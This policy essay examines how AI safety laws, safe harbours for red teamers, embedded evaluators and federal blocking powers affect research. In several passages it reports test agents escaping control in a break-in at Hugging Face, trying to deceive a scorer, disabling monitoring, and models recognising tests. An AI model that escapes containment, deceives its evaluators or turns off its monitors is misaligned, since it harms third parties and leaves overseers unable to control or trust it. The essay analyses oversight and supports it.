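Nobody has published a good study of how these laws have affected research, and there has been little time for one. The Commission couldn't fine companies for breaking the EU's duties on general-purpose models until August 2026, and SB 53 has applied for less than a year. The New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect, so they could have affected research only if people acted in anticipation of them.

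The evidence on compliance costs consists mostly of forecasts. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation predicted that the AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank whose figures the Center had used, replied that the Center had applied the cost of high-risk systems to AI generally. The forecast also predates the rules on general-purpose models. There is no independent measurement of the cost of complying with SB 53. To illustrate, a company that employed ten people full-time on compliance at $500,000 each would spend $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a developer just above the law's $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Actual spending could be several times higher.

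The evidence on whether laws have restricted model releases is anecdotal. In 2024 Meta withheld the multimodal versions of its Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. European researchers lost access to models that American researchers could download. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, but the dispute was mainly about using personal data for training, which falls under the GDPR. The AI Act's duties for such models hadn't begun. The case is decent evidence that European law can limit researchers' access to models, but not that the AI Act did so.

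The clearest withdrawal in the United States, that of Fable 5 in June 2026, followed a federal export-control order, not a state safety law. OpenAI's two-week halt in August followed a security failure. Ziosi and colleagues describe striking advances in mathematics and coding in the year after SB 53 passed. SB 53 didn't stop frontier research, but a delay of a few weeks would be almost impossible to detect unless we knew what the companies would have done without the law.

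There is also no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its research out of California because of SB 53. Moving would achieve little, since New York's law, for example, also covers models that are trained elsewhere but operate in the state. Small teams can move more easily, but the laws mostly don't cover them.

No one has published a survey asking a representative sample of AI researchers whether SB 53 or the AI Act made them drop a project. This is the most serious gap in the evidence. The New York and Illinois laws start on the same day, and only one exempts universities, so someone could fill the gap by surveying researchers and university lawyers in both states now and again a year later. Because the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, there would probably be no difference between the states, so any difference would be evidence of chilling.

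Governments have acted without waiting for such evidence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government opposed state laws on frontier AI partly because it feared their chilling effects. That fear is reasonable given what happened to pathogen research, but SB 53 is a much lighter law, and nobody has yet shown that it had a similar effect.

### When companies' own terms deter safety testing

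Companies can also deter research through their terms of use. Most researchers access frontier models through ordinary accounts, and the terms typically forbid bypassing the models' safeguards. A safety researcher may need to bypass them to test whether they work.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined seven developers and found that their terms and enforcement discouraged good-faith testing, because researchers feared losing their accounts or being sued. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The image company Midjourney, for example, suspended an artist's accounts after he showed that its model could reproduce scenes from films. Some companies ran access programmes for researchers, but these let the companies choose who evaluated them.

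A company's terms act as a ban when they clearly forbid a test, and they chill research when it is unclear how the company will apply them. An automated system that suspends accounts can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal, since both may type the same request. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on one account therefore has good reason to choose questions less likely to get it suspended. Longpre and colleagues give examples of deterred or interrupted work but no count, so the size of the loss is unknown.

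"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two promises to researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and the technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts. A university or another trusted body could vouch for researchers in advance to keep criminals from claiming the same protection. Anyone the company suspended could appeal. Hundreds of researchers and others signed a letter in support.

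The second promise matters more in everyday work, because companies suspend accounts far more readily than they sue. It is also riskier for the company, because someone who stole a vetted researcher's account could attack the model for some time before anyone intervened. Limiting the number of accounts and quickly checking unusual activity would reduce that risk without giving the company back control over which researchers take part.

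American law has moved slowly. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks for this kind of testing. It reasoned that the obstacles came mainly from the platforms' control over access, which an exemption wouldn't change. The 2025 California report supported safe harbours for outside evaluators and named third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and public information as key instruments of transparency. SB 53's findings repeat the last two but omit third-party evaluation.

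The state laws let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but they don't protect outside researchers from the company whose model caused the incident. Their whistleblower rules cover employees. In June 2026 Amazon could take its method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards directly to the White House, but a graduate student who found the same method might have lost the account needed to confirm it.

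Voluntary measures have gone further. In 2025 Longpre and other researchers proposed standard reports for AI flaws and a centre to pass them to every affected developer, since one jailbreak often works on several companies' models. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a safe-harbour statement for AI research. It applies only to companies that adopt it, so the researchers who most need protection may not get it.

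The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, contains the strongest promise so far to protect outside researchers. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent outside evaluators who respect conditions such as protecting users' data and following the company's disclosure policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Companies judge applications for access under the accompanying programme, so the promise may not help researchers they turn down. A state law could extend the same promise to anyone an independent body had vetted, which would add little burden for companies that have already accepted it in Europe.

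## Duties that make companies answerable without halting research

The promises in Europe's code of practice bind only the companies that signed it. Lawmakers who want to bind the rest have to impose duties. Requiring companies to publish a plan delays almost no research, but requiring them to get permission before training could delay a project by months. None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU requires such permission.

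### Plans, incident reports and whistleblowers

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The company chooses its own methods, but it breaks the law if it doesn't keep the commitments it publishes. This gives it a reason to keep them, but also to promise little. Research barely slows, because a small team can write the document while everyone else continues their work.

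In an early accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. If regulators punished every such ambiguity, companies might write clearer frameworks, or they might just promise less in them.

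Incident reporting is slightly more demanding. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will give them 72 hours. The EU's code of practice allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The duty gives companies a reason to prevent incidents, but a company that monitors its agents badly will also have fewer incidents to report. If two companies each have ten incidents, and one detects eight while the other detects two, officials who treat the number of reports as a measure of danger will punish the more careful company. It makes more sense to treat reported incidents leniently and reserve severe penalties for companies that hide them.

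California's definition of an incident protects some safety research. It excludes cases where a model deceives its developer in a test the developer designed to elicit deception, so a team can provoke a model into lying without filing a report each time. But it also excludes any loss of control that doesn't cause death or injury, and the Hugging Face break-in caused neither. OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if the agents' attempts to deceive the scorer counted as subverting its controls, which is open to legal dispute.

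SB 53 also forbids developers to punish certain employees for warning the authorities about catastrophic dangers, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for concerns. An executive who wants to hide a bad test result then needs everyone who saw it to stay silent. These duties don't delay research. However, the protection against punishment covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer outside that group who notices something alarming during a training run may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking.

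### Risk assessments and outside tests

Assessing risk takes more of a company's time because it requires running tests. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The EU requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to test those models, including with deliberate attacks, and to reduce any risks they find. These duties change incentives partly by creating a record. If a company has documented that its model can break into hospital networks, it can't easily tell a court later that nobody could have foreseen such an attack. A bad result may delay a release by weeks, but experiments on other models can continue.

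Outside testing limits a company's freedom to judge itself. It uses staff time and compute, and may delay a release if few testers are qualified. A bigger problem, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that outsiders have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then a misaligned model may already have done damage inside the company. Testing the model also reveals little about whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs, and the model may recognise the test. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in wider access, but the Hugging Face break-in, which happened long before any final test, supports its argument.

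The main duties and penalties in the four laws are as follows.

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and incidents, send the state summaries of internal-use risks, protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar framework, model reports and incident reports, from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
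| Illinois, SB 315 | Model and incident reports from January 2027; framework and independent audits from 2028 | Civil fines |
| EU AI Act | Document the model, test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the weights | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |

A $1 million fine is tiny for a frontier developer, but the European maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million, which is large enough to get a board's attention. The American fines probably matter more for the publicity and evidence they bring than for the money. No company is publicly known to have paid a penalty under any of these laws, but there has been little time to impose one.

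### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to that of its staff. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer host a team of them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished product. It is much harder for a company to hide problems from people who are in the office every day than from auditors who come once a year.

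Anthropic said it would do this whether or not others followed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members have company equipment and desks, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. METR will publish its assessments.

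Anthropic also hired Accenture, a much larger firm. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. It also says that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic's October update says evaluators must be financially independent and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture makes money by helping businesses use AI and is investing alongside the developer it assesses, so it at best partly meets the independence requirement.

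#### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The Federal Reserve keeps examiners on site at the largest American banks. They can demand documents, and the Fed can order a bank to change its practices or stop growing. It capped Wells Fargo's size from 2018 to 2025.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has none of this power because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and thinks an accountant in that position would probably have to step aside. The objection about power is right, because six people who are there at Anthropic's invitation can't order it to do anything. They can still embarrass it by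 leaving and saying why, which has some value.

Even real authority doesn't guarantee results. The Fed's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. A law on embedded evaluators would therefore need to specify who receives their findings and what that person must do next.

#### OpenAI's narrower version

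Altman promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI, but the programme the company announced on 16 November is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce), each with a defined subject. METR, for example, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.

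The detailed terms of outside evaluations matter, as Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI shows. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the publication rules in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so.

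Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees point out what evaluators have missed. OpenAI answered that there are no standards for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but doesn't think it meets Altman's promise, which seems a fair reading.

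Embedded evaluators need not delay much research. They take up some employees' time, and a company may worry about leaks. They also do safety research, with access that most safety researchers never get. The main danger is that a company points to their presence as proof of safety when they have seen only a small part of its work.

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September, following that month's warnings, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI) signed a two-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which tried to make outside checks normal across the industry. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor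 or evaluator does the same, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone.

The Accord's structure is sensible, and its first layer explicitly covers models that break into systems unintentionally, as OpenAI's did. But the Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026) summarises its terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories left open making the measures law later. The Accord also doesn't settle what an outside evaluator may see. OpenAI says its November programme honours the Accord, and it may well be right, since the Accord's terms are much less demanding than what Altman asked for.

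### Liability after an incident

Liability makes a company pay for harm, or change its conduct, after something has gone wrong, without restricting anything in advance. The company can in principle run any experiment it likes as long as it takes reasonable care, so it has a reason to look for cheap precautions that no regulator has thought of. But fear of a lawsuit can also stop experiments that would have been careful.

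California's suit against OpenAI is the first large test of company accountability after an AI agent's attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating after the Hugging Face break-in (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws, and its title page doesn't mention SB 53.

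The first law forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. The state doesn't have to prove that a customer lost money. Penalties are up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. Eighty violations would cost OpenAI at most $200,000, but counting one for each of a million Californians who relied on a misleading statement would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion.

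The second law lets the state act against a public nuisance, something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people at once. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Local governments in California have used nuisance law against three paint manufacturers, which agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million over lead paint. That paint was already in people's homes, whereas the Hugging Face attack did limited damage to one company, so Bonta probably has to persuade the court that OpenAI's continuing tests endanger everyone else.

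#### What each side says

The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment, removed the protections it gives its public products, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts and other public material.

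OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. It says that since July it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. Courts often judge reasonable care partly by what others do, so it helps OpenAI if the rest of the industry took similar precautions. But having the same problem as other companies isn't much of a defence if all of them were careless.

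The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened. OpenAI's published report says its own security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. The two may refer to different moments, but the difference could matter a great deal because the court will want to know exactly what the company knew and when.

#### What the suit could do to research

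The complaint criticises OpenAI both for weak containment and for removing safeguards during experiments. The first criticism is much easier to support. A company can't measure how dangerous a model is while its safeguards are on, so a ruling that treated removing them as careless in itself would deter tests that safety advocates want. A ruling that instead required stronger isolation and working monitors would keep those tests legal and make them safer.

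Bonta also uses OpenAI's safety publications against it. Boone reports that the complaint cites the company's disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring, and its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. An attorney general can hardly ignore such evidence, but a company lawyer who reads the complaint may advise researchers to publish less. Judges and lawmakers could reduce this chilling effect by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for lower penalties and concealment as a reason for higher ones.

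Amodei argues in his November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, that obeying safety laws shouldn't protect a company from being sued. This seems right for a field where rules soon go out of date. If passing a required test gave immunity, a company that discovered a danger the test missed would have little financial reason to fix it. A court could still accept compliance as some evidence of care.

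### Three federal proposals

Three proposals in Congress in 2026 would combine several of these duties. They differ most on who checks the companies, how easily the government could block a model, and what states could still do.

| Proposal | Outside audits | Enforcement and blocking | State law | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Federal auditing standards | Up to $1 million a day | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
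| FRONTIER Act | The government licenses the auditors | The Commerce Department makes rules and oversees licences | State attorneys general can receive incident reports | Introduced in July, in two House committees |
| Anthropic's bill | Auditors register but need no licence | Commerce must persuade a federal court | Overrides some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised to revise it |

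Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the first proposal, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Large developers would have to publish frameworks much like California's, which would include how they manage risks from models they use internally. Trahan's office said that the draft would make the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois federal, and that state attorneys general could still enforce them.

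Safety groups objected mainly to the limit on states. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned today's minimum into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little in exchange for stopping states from acting. But parts of the industry want a single national rule. Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million from technology investors and an OpenAI executive, backed overriding state laws even without an equivalent federal standard. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) calls that position untenable because voters overwhelmingly want regulation.

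The industry usually complains that 50 different state laws would be unworkable. That objection is reasonable in general but weaker for the laws on frontier AI, whose definitions hardly differ. A company facing deadlines of 15 days and 72 hours can meet both by sending every regulator a report within 72 hours.

Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, whose main addition is an audit system. Restrepo explains that the very largest developers would have to hire licensed verification organisations to assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards continuously, and an under secretary of commerce would write the licensing rules. Licensing should keep out auditors who approve everything. It could also cause a shortage of auditors at first, but this would delay research little if companies can keep working while they wait. The bill will expire if it does not become law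 before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

#### Anthropic's changing position

Anthropic's own proposals would be harder to comply with. In June the company called for the federal government to have authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, which it said went beyond any proposal then in Congress. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei also wanted mandatory testing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would tie penalties to global revenue, and it opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's framework.

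The draft bill that Politico published in October was much more cautious. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

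Shakeel Hashim objected in Transformer that this made blocking much harder than the FRONTIER Act would, and that auditors could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The bill would let developers pay auditors as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but developers could still choose an auditor with a reputation for leniency. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In November Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

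In its June framework, Anthropic listed four kinds of catastrophic risk, the fourth being automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The October draft doesn't include that fourth risk among its grounds for blocking a model, a difference that seems to have received little attention. If a company lost track of how its AI was building the next AI, the government might therefore have no ground to step in until a weapon, an attack or an escape was imminent.

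### Power to block training or internal use

How a blocking power affects research depends on what officials can block. If they block only a release, the company loses revenue, but its researchers can keep studying the model and may have more time to do so. Blocking internal use takes the model away from both capabilities and safety researchers, unless the order makes an exception. Blocking training prevents anyone from learning what the model would have been like.

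Officials also have the least evidence before training, when they can rely only on forecasts and results from smaller models. Once a company is using the model internally, they can examine what the model has done. Waiting until release may be too late, as the Hugging Face incident showed. There is therefore a good case for giving officials some power over internal use, and a much weaker one for requiring approval before every large training run.

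In June, Amodei compared AI regulation with aviation, where regulators certify an aircraft design before airlines fly passengers in it, and manufacturers can still do research on the ground. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) summarises his plan as outside testing before release, with the government able to stop a model that fails, but only over the four named risks and with safeguards against political favouritism. A rule on internal use goes further than pre-release testing, because some of the danger arises while a model is still inside the company.

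Waiting periods and compute caps can limit internal use without giving an official discretion over each model, because they would apply automatically to every covered company. Investors didn't seem alarmed by a short waiting period. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced its own 14-day wait. The main difficulty is an order against one company, which could be arbitrary in a way that a general rule can't be.

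Such an order can be narrow. Officials could first require a company to cut its test agents off from the internet, then limit how many run at once, then forbid using the model to automate research, and stop training only if nothing else worked. Cutting off internet access would have dealt with the immediate danger after the Hugging Face attack. An order should normally let safety staff keep examining the model in isolation, because otherwise nobody can find the fault and so justify lifting the order.

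#### Deadlines

An order that halts a project is expensive even if the company eventually gets it overturned. If a project using a quarter of Anthropic's compute were halted for 30 days, the idle chips would cost about $450 million at the company's recent rate of spending. Anthropic could reduce that loss by moving most of the chips to other work, but a rival might still gain a month.

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people submits its plan to the Food and Drug Administration and can generally begin after 30 days unless the agency objects, so a backlog there doesn't stop the trial. A similar default would suit reviews of how AI companies use their models internally. It would be too risky for a model that has already attacked someone. In that case, the company should have to show that it has fixed the problem before restarting.

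#### Grounds and appeal

An order should state the danger officials fear, their evidence for it and what the company must do to get the order lifted. If the June order against Fable 5 was as vague as Anthropic says, the company had to guess what would satisfy the government. Some evidence, such as a working method for attacking power stations, may have to stay secret, but a judge can see it in private.

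Anthropic's October draft would provide the strongest protection, because the government would have to convince a court before blocking anything. That process is too slow for an emergency. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, by the complaint's account, which would have left a judge little time to review a petition. An agency that can act first but must defend its decision in court soon afterwards would be faster and still answerable. American federal courts already work this way in urgent disputes. A judge can issue a temporary order after hearing only one side, and the order usually expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it.

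#### Review dates

An emergency order on an AI model could likewise lapse after 14 days unless a court renewed it, and a longer order could lapse after perhaps 90 days unless officials produced new evidence. The exact periods matter less than requiring officials to justify an extension. If an order has no expiry date, the company has to persuade the agency to lift it, and an agency that fears blame for the next accident will seldom act quickly. The federal pause on virus research that began in 2014 had no fixed end and lasted three years, even for projects that officials might have cleared sooner.

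Lawmakers should also set a date for reviewing the power itself. A definition of dangerous internal use that makes sense in 2027 could cover an ordinary university laboratory by 2030, as chips get cheaper and small models improve.
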